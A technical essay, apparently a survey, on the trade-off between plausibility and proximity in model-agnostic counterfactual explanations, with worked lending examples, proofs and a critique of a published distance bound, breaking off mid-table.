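# The trade-off between plausibility and proximity in model-agnostic counterfactual explanations

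## What a counterfactual explanation is and what is asked of it

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine learning model would have to differ for the model to make a different decision. The original input is called the factual, and the altered version that receives the desired decision is called the counterfactual. The usual example is lending. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the starting point for most later work, describe an applicant whom a bank refuses at an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. The explanation does not reveal the model's internal workings, and the applicant does not need to know them.

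One refusal has many counterfactuals, and some are much better than others. Suppose the applicant is 22, has worked full time for five years, earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. One counterfactual changes only the years of full-time work, from five to seven. The change is small, but it describes a 22-year-old who has worked full time since the age of 15, and the bank has probably never had such an applicant. Another counterfactual raises the income to £36,000 and cuts the debt to £3,000. Applicants like that are common, but reaching this one takes two substantial changes. The trade-off between plausibility and proximity is the choice between these two kinds of counterfactual, which *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) draws as two paths across a model's decision boundary: a short one that ends outside the region where real cases lie, and a longer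 one that stays inside it.

### From the closest counterfactual to the plausible one

Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a "closest possible world" from the philosophy of counterfactual statements and turned it into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the factual, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f the model, and y′ the prediction the person wants. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model's output on x′ equals y′. The function d measures the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how heavily a missed prediction counts against a short distance. In practice the authors solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the prediction is close enough to the target. The maximum over λ therefore acts as a constraint, since any candidate that misses y′ becomes arbitrarily expensive as λ grows.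 What remains is the search for the least distance subject to f(x′) = y′, and its solution is the closest counterfactual. (Some later papers attach the weight to the distance instead, so that a large value there means staying near the factual.)

They suggest defining d as the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies in the data. A feature that varies a lot can then change more for the same increase in d. Using a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged.

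This objective does not require that x′ could exist. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactuals set race, coded as 0 or 1, to 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When race was forced to be 0 or 1, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4. Scaling each change by the feature's spread fixed this, and the same student then needed a higher exam score but no change in grade average. But scaling works on one feature at a time, so it cannot rule out the 22-year-old with seven years of full-time work, since both values are ordinary on their own. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is.

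Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, wrote that second demand into the problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; \hat{p}_{y'}(x') \ge \delta$$

The symbol p̂ with the subscript y′ is an estimate, learned from training cases of the desired class, of how densely such cases lie around x′. The threshold δ is the lowest density that counts as realistic. The solution is the plausible counterfactual, which can never be nearer than the closest one because the extra condition only removes candidates. Both definitions are still in use, and *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) presents them together before introducing a new image method.

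A density threshold is one of several rules for plausibility. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes three in use: every feature must lie in its admissible range, the counterfactual must lie where data are dense, or the counterfactual must be a real case or resemble a typical one. The 22-year-old would pass the range rule. The extra distance needed for plausibility therefore depends on which rule a method adopts and how strictly it applies that rule.

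### The properties, and two that are easy to confuse

Researchers judge counterfactuals on several properties. A counterfactual is valid if it receives the desired prediction, and a method's validity is the share of its counterfactuals that do. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the factual under a stated distance measure. If an extra £10,000 of income would secure a loan, an extra £50,000 is equally valid but much less useful.

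Sparsity is how few features change. It often goes with proximity, but the two can differ because a method can change ten features slightly or one feature a lot. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, preferably data from the desired class. Diversity is how much several counterfactuals for the same factual differ from each other. In *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) argue for offering several counterfactuals because a set is more likely to contain one that suits preferences the person never stated. Actionability is whether the person could make the changes, which rules out a different birthplace or a lower age.

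The early methods aimed only for validity and proximity. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) observe in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, that this often produces unrealistic or impractical explanations.

Plausibility and actionability are often confused. Karimi and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is denied a US visa to attend a conference. Students with the same field and academic record but another birthplace may well get the visa, so a counterfactual that changes the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. A counterfactual can also be actionable but implausible, as when a person takes a series of feasible steps and ends up with a combination of features so rare that the model has no firm basis for its prediction.

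The loan applicant shows why checking each feature separately is not enough. Years of work can increase, and seven is an allowed value, but the applicant needs two more years to reach it and will then be 24, not 22. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, point out more generally that holding immutable features fixed and keeping the others in range does not ensure that a counterfactual lies where real data do. They call this stronger requirement "data support" and use "plausibility" for the weaker one, so "plausibility" can mean different things in different papers.

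### What a method needs to know about the model

A model-agnostic method needs only query access, meaning that it can submit inputs to the model and receive the outputs. It therefore works on any model, including one that a vendor keeps behind an interface. Karimi and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Query access, in their stricter sense, gives only the predicted label. Class-probability access adds the model's confidence. Gradient access gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and white-box access gives all the parameters. Many authors group the first two levels as "black-box" access.

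Gradients show which way to change an input during a search. Without them, a method has to try altered inputs and check the model's outputs. Useful gradients exist only for differentiable models such as neural networks. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a threshold, so its gradient gives a search no direction. A gradient-based method can therefore be useless to a bank that runs a random forest, even if its formula is written for an unspecified model f.

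The 2017 paper's title refers to explanations without opening the black box, but its method uses ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser for training neural networks. The software that computes the counterfactual therefore needs access to the model's internals, even though the applicant never sees them.

The main table in the 2020 review by Verma and colleagues covers 29 methods. Ten need only black-box access, nine need gradients, eight need the complete model, and two can work with either black-box access or gradients. Only three of the ten black-box methods do anything to keep counterfactuals near real data, so someone who wanted realistic counterfactuals for an arbitrary model had few options at the time.

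A model-agnostic method needs more than query access to the model if its counterfactuals are to be plausible. Plausibility depends on the data, so the method needs either the training cases or a density model or generator fitted to them. Karimi and colleagues doubt that an organisation would give an outside party its training data, its parameters or even unlimited queries, so a model-agnostic method may still have to run in-house.

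### Two purposes

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci find broad agreement in the literature that counterfactuals serve two purposes. A counterfactual can show where the model's decision boundary lies near a particular person, or it can recommend what that person should do. In Karimi and colleagues' terms, a loan applicant may ask what profile would have received the loan, or what actions would have led to that profile. One counterfactual may not be able to answer both questions.

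The closest counterfactual is well suited to locating the decision boundary because, by definition, every input nearer to the factual must receive the same refusal. A more distant counterfactual doesn't guarantee this, and it can mislead. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a counterfactual that differs from the closest one only in also changing the applicant's gender from female to male. The extra change doesn't affect the prediction, but the applicant would take gender for a cause. Changes that a method adds for the sake of realism carry the same risk. If a counterfactual raises both income and age because the two go together in the data, the applicant cannot tell which of them changed the prediction.

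An unrealistic counterfactual can still be useful. Wachter and colleagues point out that an applicant may want to check the bank's record for mistakes, and a typing error can change one field without changing the others. They also note that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race. That may be grounds for contesting the decision, even though people cannot change their race.

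A recommendation is different because the applicant has to become the counterfactual or something close to it. Telling a 22-year-old to have seven years of full-time work is no help, however close that profile is to their own, so some extra distance is worth accepting for plausibility. Even a plausible profile does not specify the actions needed to reach it. Karimi and colleagues stress that features influence one another, so working out those actions requires causal knowledge that most methods lack.

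Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never makes an error, its plausible counterfactuals stay the same when one drops the condition f(x′) = y′ from the problem. One could then compute them from the data without consulting the model, so they might be sound advice but would reveal nothing specific to that model. Real classifiers do make errors, so this is a limiting case, but it suggests that a method that puts a great deal of weight on plausibility may reveal little about the model. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that, in practice, a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that has learned nothing plausible, and so hide the model's fault.

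### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a tiny change to an input that flips a model's prediction without changing what the input means. In one well-known case, an image classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle. Searching for an adversarial example is almost the same as searching for the closest counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

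The simplest case makes the overlap exact. Suppose that near the factual the model's score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights of the features and b is a constant, and let s be the score at which the decision flips. The shortest step to that score, in L2 distance, is

$$\Delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that with suitable settings the 2017 method and two standard attacks on classifiers all return this step. The step depends on the weights and the gap in score but not on the distribution of real cases, so it moves straight toward the boundary even if no real input lies there.

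Freiesleben explains why the closest counterfactual for an image is so often a bad one. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the classes lie far apart within it. The model must still assign a class to everything in between. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the label means little. The effect is weaker for loan records, which have fewer features and simpler dependencies among them, but it still occurs. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she has.

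Freiesleben also distinguishes the two concepts by error, since an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly and usually should be. A model that never erred would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Requiring plausibility helps because it moves the search towards regions with data, where models err less, but it does not rule out adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues show that a counterfactual method that searches through a generative model has the same objective as an attack that does so, provided that both use the same generator and all features are free to change. A realistic-looking applicant whom the model accepts by mistake would still count as an adversarial example, which is one reason to estimate density from cases of the desired class, as Artelt and Hammer do, rather than from all the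 data.

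## Why requiring realism cannot shorten the distance

A plausibility requirement only removes candidates, so for any model and dataset, it cannot bring the nearest counterfactual closer. The extra distance depends on the model and the data, and can range from zero to an arbitrarily large multiple of the original distance.

### The inequality

Let V contain every input that receives the desired prediction, and let R contain every input that meets the chosen plausibility requirement. For a factual x and a distance d, define

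$$d_C = \min_{x' \in V} d(x, x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_P = \min_{x' \in V \cap R} d(x, x')$$

Then d_C is the distance to the closest counterfactual, d_P is the distance to the plausible counterfactual, and d_C ≤ d_P. The plausible counterfactual x* receives the desired prediction, so it belongs to V. Since d_C is the smallest distance from x to any member of V, d_C ≤ d(x, x*) = d_P.

The two distances are equal exactly when some closest counterfactual is plausible. If one is, it belongs to both V and R, and nothing in V is nearer. Conversely, if the distances are equal, the nearest plausible counterfactual is as near as anything in V, so it is a closest counterfactual. Requiring realism therefore increases the distance for exactly those people whose closest counterfactuals are all implausible.

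The proof also works for any further condition. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) study models that combine many decision trees, and they require a counterfactual to lie in both a plausible set and an actionable one. Each requirement can only raise the minimum distance or leave it unchanged. Similarly, tightening a density threshold never brings the plausible counterfactual closer, because every input that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one.

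A minimum distance to an approved input may not exist. If a model approves only scores strictly above 0.5, for example, one can keep finding approved inputs closer to the boundary without ever reaching a closest one. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring the desired class to win by a small fixed margin. There may also be no plausible counterfactual at any distance, if every approved input is implausible.

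Because the inequality holds for each person, it also holds for averages and medians over the same group, and for the share of people with a counterfactual within a given distance. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this last form for image classifiers. For any limit on the size of a change, the share of images that realistic changes can cause to be misclassified is no larger than the share that unrestricted changes can.

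Many methods do not impose plausibility as a strict condition and instead add a penalty to the objective, which then becomes

$$\lambda\,\ell(x') + d(x, x') + \mu\,\rho(x')$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss, ρ measures how implausible x′ is, and λ and μ are weights. Let x₀ minimise the first two terms and x₁ minimise all three. Since nothing beats x₀ on the first two terms,

$$\lambda\,\ell(x_0) + d(x, x_0) \;\le\; \lambda\,\ell(x_1) + d(x, x_1)$$

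So x₁ can be nearer than x₀ only if its prediction loss is larger. This means a plausibility penalty can shorten the distance only by letting the counterfactual fall further short of the desired prediction. Distance comparisons should therefore always report validity too.

### From "density above zero" to a threshold

Pawelczyk and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on predictive multiplicity, gave both sides of the comparison formal definitions. Their sparse counterfactual minimises an Lp distance, usually L1 or L2, over all inputs with the desired prediction. Their data-supported counterfactual minimises the same distance over those inputs that also satisfy

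$$p_{\text{data}}(x') > 0$$

where p_data is the density of the distribution that real cases come from. Despite its name, a sparse counterfactual may change every feature, because the definition limits the total change and not the number of features. It is the closest counterfactual under another name. The authors remark that data support "comes at a cost", and in places they call sparse counterfactuals provably less costly. The definitions support only the weaker statement in their conclusion, that data-supported counterfactuals are at least as costly.

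Under some common density models, requiring positive density excludes nothing. A Gaussian distribution, a mixture of Gaussians and a kernel density estimate with Gaussian kernels all have positive density everywhere. If a bank fits any of these to its loan applicants, even an applicant with minus ten years of work experience has a tiny positive density. The sparse and the data-supported counterfactual are therefore the same input under these models.

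The opposite difficulty arises when real cases lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the feature space. Such a surface has no volume, so the data have no density in the ordinary sense. "Density above zero" must therefore mean that the input lies on the surface.

A method that uses a Gaussian therefore needs a threshold above zero, such as the δ in the definition by Artelt and Hammer. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, they show that a density of at least δ is equivalent to

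$$(x' - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x' - \mu) \;\le\; c$$

where c depends on δ and Σ but not on x′. The left-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance of x′ from the mean. With one feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations between x′ and the mean. With several, it also takes account of correlations, so a combination that goes against the usual pattern scores high even when each value on its own is ordinary. A lower density threshold gives a larger c and admits more unusual combinations.

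### An example with two correlated features

Suppose a lender records income and savings. Both are standardised, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and together they follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.9. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both, at (−1, −1). The model approves anyone whose income is at least 0.5 and ignores savings. For income a and savings b, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

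$$m^2(a, b) = \frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{0.19}$$

The closest counterfactual raises income to 0.5 and leaves savings unchanged, so its L1 and L2 distances from the applicant are both 1.5. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 11.3, compared with 1.05 for the applicant. About one person in 290 has a combination of income and savings at least that unusual. Among people with an income of 0.5, savings average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so savings of −1 are more than three standard deviations below that average.

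The lender tightens the cap on the squared Mahalanobis distance with each row of the table. Each row gives the nearest approved input that satisfies the cap, which in this example is the same input under L1 and L2.

| Cap on squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of people within the cap | Counterfactual (income, savings) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
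| 9 | 99% | (0.5, −0.84) | 2 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 86% | (0.5, −0.39) | 2 | 2.11 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 39% | (0.5, 0.07) | 2 | 2.57 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 12% | (0.5, 0.45) | 2 | 2.95 | 2.09 |

The last row is the most probable point on the decision boundary. Any cap below 0.25 excludes every approved input. A cap of 12 would change nothing, because the closest counterfactual already satisfies it.

The distance that realism adds also depends on how one measures it. A cap of 4 adds 40% to the L1 distance but only 8% to the L2 distance, because L2 combines the changes in income and savings by Pythagoras' theorem. The number of changed features doubles as soon as the cap has any effect.

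The closest counterfactual is unrealistic because income and savings are correlated. If they were independent, (0.5, −1) would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.25 and would meet the cap of 4. The cap adds distance only when the correlation exceeds about 0.71. Whether it does so also depends on the choice of d. If the lender measured the change from the applicant by Mahalanobis distance, the closest counterfactual would be (0.5, 0.35), which raises savings along with income and meets the cap with no added distance.

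The example fits one Gaussian to all applicants. Artelt and Hammer use the desired class, which here would mean fitting the Gaussian only to approved applicants. Under a cap of 4, that change moves the counterfactual to (0.5, −0.23) and raises its L1 distance from 2.11 to 2.27. Approved applicants have higher savings on average, so low savings are more unusual among them.

On real data the increase can be far larger. Artelt and Hammer computed counterfactuals with and without a density threshold on five small datasets. They set the threshold at the median density of the training cases in the desired class, which is strict, since half of those cases would fail it. For softmax regression, a linear classifier that can handle several classes, the median L1 distance rose from 5.0 to 9.54 on house prices, from 1.80 to 4.06 on iris flowers and from 5.19 to 49.59 on wines. These figures are relevant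 to the inequality because they come from convex problems, in which a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum. Artelt and Hammer solved one such problem for each Gaussian in a mixture and kept the nearest result.

### Data on a flat subspace

As the correlation in the lending example approaches 1, the applicants cluster more tightly around the line where income equals savings. In the limit, the only realistic input on the boundary is (0.5, 0.5), at an L2 distance of 2.12. The closest counterfactual is at a distance of 1.5. The realistic one is √2 times as far away because the line of applicants is at a 45-degree angle to the direction in which the model's score rises fastest.

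The general case works the same way. Suppose that all real cases lie on a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, and that the model is linear, with score f(x) = w·x + b. The vector w is the normal of the decision boundary, meaning that it points at right angles to it. Let g be the amount by which the factual's score falls short of approval. As in the comparison with adversarial examples, the shortest step to the boundary points along w, and its L2 length is

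$$d_C = \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A realistic change v has to stay within the subspace and still raise the score by g, so that w·v ≥ g. Split w into a part that lies along the subspace, w∥, and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w·v when v lies along the subspace, so w·v is at most ‖w∥‖‖v‖, with equality when v points along w∥. If θ is the angle between w and the subspace, then ‖w∥‖ = ‖w‖ cos θ, and

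$$d_P = \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta} = \frac{d_C}{\cos\theta}$$

At 0 degrees the two distances are equal. Requiring realism doubles the distance at 60 degrees and multiplies it by 5.8 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees every real case has the same score, so no change within the subspace can alter the decision. The formula assumes that real cases fill the whole subspace. If they occupy only part of it, the required point may lie outside that part, in which case the plausible counterfactual is even farther away or does not exist.

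The angle can be large without any loss of accuracy. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) prove that when a linear boundary tilts along a direction in which the data do not vary, each case's distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle, while every case keeps its classification. Two lenders' models could therefore agree on every real applicant and give one applicant the same plausible counterfactual, yet that applicant's closest counterfactual could be several times nearer under one model than under the other.

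Their result still holds when the data are only nearly flat. In one calculation, the variance in the narrow direction is a millionth of the variance in the main direction. Tilting the boundary's normal from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of cases, so the model's measured accuracy would hardly change. On perfectly flat data, the same tilt would raise the factor 1/cos θ from 1.01 to 6.4.

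### The claim that realism at most doubles the distance

The basic inequality puts no upper limit on how much distance realism can add. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose one in their Proposition 1, which states that a data-supported counterfactual is less than twice as far from the original input as a sparse one. A general limit would tell an applicant who asked for realistic advice the worst case in advance, but the 80-degree case exceeds this one, and the proof shows why.

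The setting is a perfect generative model, a function h that turns latent codes into inputs and produces every real case, including the factual x. The inputs that h can produce form the data manifold. Take any approved input x₁, on the manifold or off it, and let m be the point on the manifold nearest to x₁. Then

$$\lVert x - m \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x - x_1 \rVert + \lVert x_1 - m \rVert \;\le\; 2\,\lVert x - x_1 \rVert$$

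The first step holds by the triangle inequality, because going from x to m directly is no longer than going through x₁. The second step holds because x is also on the manifold, so it cannot be nearer to x₁ than m is. If x₁ is the closest counterfactual, then m is a realistic input at most twice as far from x as x₁ is.

This proves the bound only if the model approves m. The published proof takes that for granted when it writes f(x₁) = +1 = f(h(z̃)), where h(z̃) is the point called m here. In other words, it assumes that the classifier gives an input off the manifold the same label as the nearest point on it. The proposition does not list this as a condition, and a trained model has no general reason to satisfy it. (Even with the condition, the argument gives "at most twice", not "less than twice".)

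Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the same argument two years earlier and stated the condition openly. They show how to modify any classifier so that each input gets the label the original classifier gives to the nearest point on the manifold. The modified classifier agrees with the original on all real cases, so it has the same accuracy. They prove (Theorem 2) that, for the modified classifier, the smallest change that alters the label is at least half as large as the smallest realistic change that does so. They offer the construction as a way to make a classifier more robust and do not claim that ordinary classifiers have this property.

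For a classifier that labels each point by its nearest real profile, two is the best possible bound. If real applicants have only two profiles, 10 units apart, with one refused and one approved, the boundary lies halfway between them. The closest counterfactual for a refused applicant is then 5 units away, and the only realistic one is 10 units away.

Suppose the real cases lie on a flat subspace and a linear classifier gives every input the label of its nearest point on that subspace. Moving at right angles to the subspace then never changes the label, so the normal w lies along the subspace, the angle θ is zero, and requiring realism adds no distance. This labelling condition therefore rules out every tilted boundary, including the one at 80 degrees. In that example, if the real cases lie along the horizontal axis, the factual is at the origin, and the closest counterfactual is at a distance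 of 1, then the counterfactual is at about (0.17, 0.98), almost straight above the factual. The nearest real point to it, (0.17, 0), is still refused, and the first approved real point is at (5.8, 0).

With a nonlinear model, there is no limit to how many times farther away the closest plausible counterfactual can be than the closest counterfactual of any kind. Suppose the real cases lie on a line, and the nearest approved one is 10 units from the factual. Suppose the model also approves a tiny region just off the line, 0.01 units from the factual. No real case falls inside that region, so it doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The closest counterfactual is then 0.01 units away and the closest plausible one is 10 units away, a ratio of 1,000. Moving the region closer to the factual increases the ratio without limit. Tanay and Griffin describe and dispute an early explanation of adversarial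 examples, which was that neural networks contain many small regions like this one.

Measurements on neural networks also exceed the factor-of-two bound. Fawzi and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then estimated the smallest change that altered a classifier's label, both without restriction and with the altered image confined to what the generator could produce. The 25th percentile of the restricted distance was 2.2 to 8.5 times that of the unrestricted distance for three networks on house numbers, and about 4 to 30 times for three networks on CIFAR-10. If the restricted distance were at most twice the unrestricted one for every image, the same would be true of the percentiles. The distances are estimates, and a search that misses the nearest realistic image would inflate the ratio,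 so the ratio of 2.2 alone would prove little, but a ratio of 30 is harder to attribute to the search.

Pawelczyk and colleagues expect a greater distance in practice, which they attribute to imperfect encoders and decoders. That explanation is incomplete. The examples above assume a perfect generator, and the classifier's behaviour away from the data is still enough to break the bound. Artelt and Hammer's medians for softmax regression also more than doubled on four of their five datasets, but their density threshold is stricter than the condition in the proposition, so those results are not a test of it.

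### Exact minimisers and actual searches

The inequality compares two exact minima, but in practice a method returns the best input it has found by the time it stops. The "closest" counterfactual from an imperfect search can therefore be farther away and less realistic than the plausible one. In the lending example, a random search for the closest counterfactual might stop at (0.9, −1.8). The model approves that input, but its L2 distance is 2.06 and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 37. The plausible counterfactual under a cap of 4 is nearer, at 1.62, and far more realistic.

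Such errors are common. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that practical counterfactuals are rarely guaranteed to be the closest, because the search algorithms use heuristics. This increases their distance from the factual and also weakens them as explanations. According to the same paper, a counterfactual without that guarantee may place no real restriction on how a complex model behaves around the factual.

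Parmentier and Vidal add that heuristic searches can be sensitive to their starting point, so one person may receive different explanations on different runs. For tree ensembles, Khouna and colleagues report that heuristics regularly return counterfactuals more than ten times as far away as necessary. They also warn that some people may get near-minimal advice while others get needlessly demanding advice. A tenfold error could easily hide the distance that a plausibility requirement adds.

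Exact methods exist for some models. Parmentier and Vidal translate a tree ensemble into linear constraints on continuous and yes-or-no variables, which standard optimisation software can solve to a proven minimum. They add plausibility through an isolation forest, an outlier detector that treats a case as unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the others. Because an isolation forest also consists of trees, it fits into the same constraints. Their method finds optimal counterfactuals within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on data with more than fifty features. Khouna and colleagues use a different type of solver for the same problem and find that it performs best overall across ten datasets.

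These methods need access to the trees themselves, so they are not model-agnostic in the sense of needing only query access. The same applies to MACE, the method in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), despite the paper's title. MACE works for several types of model, but it has to translate the whole model into logical formulas. In the paper's comparisons, it always found closer counterfactuals than the earlier methods did, so those methods had not found the closest ones.

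An efficient exact method for computing counterfactuals for every model is unlikely. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results showing that the problem is easy for a single decision tree but NP-hard for ensembles of trees and for standard neural networks. NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper also proves a limit on approximation for Wachter and colleagues' combined objective of prediction loss and distance. With yes-or-no features, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution even within a factor of the optimum that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

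Requiring plausibility can itself make an easy problem hard. An efficient algorithm finds the closest counterfactual for a single linear threshold unit with yes-or-no features, but the problem becomes NP-complete when a neural network determines which inputs count as plausible. All of these are worst-case results, so they are compatible with solvers that finish in seconds on particular ensembles. They also mostly do not cover continuous features.

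A published comparison may still show a plausible method with a shorter average distance than a "closest" one. Because requiring realism cannot shorten the minimum distance, the possible reasons are limited. The plausible method may have returned invalid counterfactuals, each method's average may cover only the people for whom it succeeded, or the "closest" method may have minimised a different distance from the one in the table. If none of these applies, its search missed the minimum for at least some people. For those people, the "closest" method should return the plausible counterfactual, which is valid and nearer.

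## Measuring the distance: changed features, norms, earth mover's distance and diversity

Common distance measures differ in whether they count the changed features or add up the sizes of the changes, in how they weigh a numerical change, such as a pay rise, against a categorical one, such as a change of job, and in whether they apply to one person or to a group.

### Counting changes and adding them up

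Let δ_j be the change in feature j from the factual to the counterfactual, with all features on a common scale. Four standard measures combine these changes:

$$L_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\} \qquad L_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j| \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \qquad L_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

L0 is the number of changed features. An applicant can use it to see how many things to work on but not how much work each one takes, since a raise of £10 and a raise of £10,000 both count as one change. L1 is the total amount of change. L2 also grows with every change but depends mostly on the largest ones, and L∞ is the largest single change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides existing methods into those that minimise the set of changed features and those that minimise a distance such as L1. The two kinds can return different explanations for the same person.

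Realistic counterfactuals often have to change correlated features together, which raises L0 and L1 more than L2, as in the earlier lending example. If one feature changes by t, changing a second by a much smaller amount e raises L1 by e but L2 by only about e²/(2t), and leaves L∞ unchanged.

L0 can be much higher when a method returns real cases, because another person's record usually differs from the applicant's on many features. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compared several variants of DiCE, a method and software package that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, the variant that picks real training cases had a sparsity score (roughly the number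 of features changed) of 12.2, while the variant that alters features at random scored 1.8. Both found a valid counterfactual for every applicant tested.

A counterfactual with few changes can still be very unrealistic. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) compares methods on Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. It measures realism by log-likelihood under a density model, where higher means more typical of the data. DiCE changed 2.2 features on average, and its counterfactuals had a median log-likelihood of −24,752. Growing Spheres, which samples points farther and farther from the factual until one crosses the decision boundary, changed all 14 features and had a median of 345. Growing Spheres has no plausibility requirement, so its better score is probably a by-product of where its many small changes happened to land. Some people have a realistic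 counterfactual that changes a single feature, so *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) is too strong in stating that there is always a trade-off between sparsity and realism.

### Features in different units

Before adding changes together, a method has to put pounds, years and job categories on one scale. Wachter and colleagues' solution for numerical features, which DiCE also uses, is to divide each change by the median absolute deviation:

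$$\text{MAD}_j = \text{median}_i \,\bigl|\, x_{ij} - \text{median}(x_j) \,\bigr|$$

Here x_ij is person i's value on feature j. A few millionaires barely affect the median absolute deviation but can greatly inflate a standard deviation. However, the median absolute deviation is zero if more than half of the people share one value, as with capital gains, which most people do not have. Dividing by it then fails, so a method needs a fallback for such features.

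Gower distance handles numbers and categories together. It averages a score s_j over all p features:

$$G(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} s_j, \qquad s_j = \begin{cases} |\delta_j| / \text{range}_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is numerical} \\ 1 \text{ if changed, else } 0 & \text{if feature } j \text{ is categorical} \end{cases}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 for values within the observed ranges. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for example, uses this distance. Furman and colleagues instead combine the Euclidean distance on the continuous features with a count of changed categories, and weight the two parts by the number of features of each type.

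These formulas determine how large a numerical change counts as much as a change of category. Suppose incomes range from £0 to £200,000 with a median absolute deviation of £10,000. Under Gower distance, a change of occupation counts as much as a £200,000 raise. DiCE averages the scaled numerical changes and the 0-or-1 categorical changes separately, so with equal numbers of both types of feature, a change of occupation counts as much as a £10,000 raise. Neither formula accounts for how hard a change is to make. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a new degree is hard to obtain however common degrees are in the data. Only experiments with people can show whether any of these formulas matches their sense of distance.

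Percentile shift measures each change by the share of people it passes:

$$|F_j(x'_j) - F_j(x_j)|$$

where F_j(v) is the share of people whose value on feature j is at most v. A £6,000 raise in the middle of the income distribution might pass 15% of applicants, while the same raise among top earners passes almost nobody. A method that minimises percentile shift therefore treats the top earner's raise as the smaller change. Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, suggest the opposite for effort, since they expect a value near the median to be easier to move than an extreme one. Percentile shift is thus better at showing how far someone's rank would change than how hard the change would be.

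### The cost is guaranteed only in the measure being minimised

Requiring a counterfactual to be realistic cannot reduce the minimum of the distance being minimized, but it can reduce the counterfactual's distance under a different measure. Suppose an applicant is at (0, 0), the model approves when x₁ + 0.9x₂ is at least 1.9, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in all real cases. The nearest realistic approved input is then (1, 1).

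| Counterfactual | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-closest: (1.9, 0) | 1 | 1.90 | 1.900 | 1.90 |
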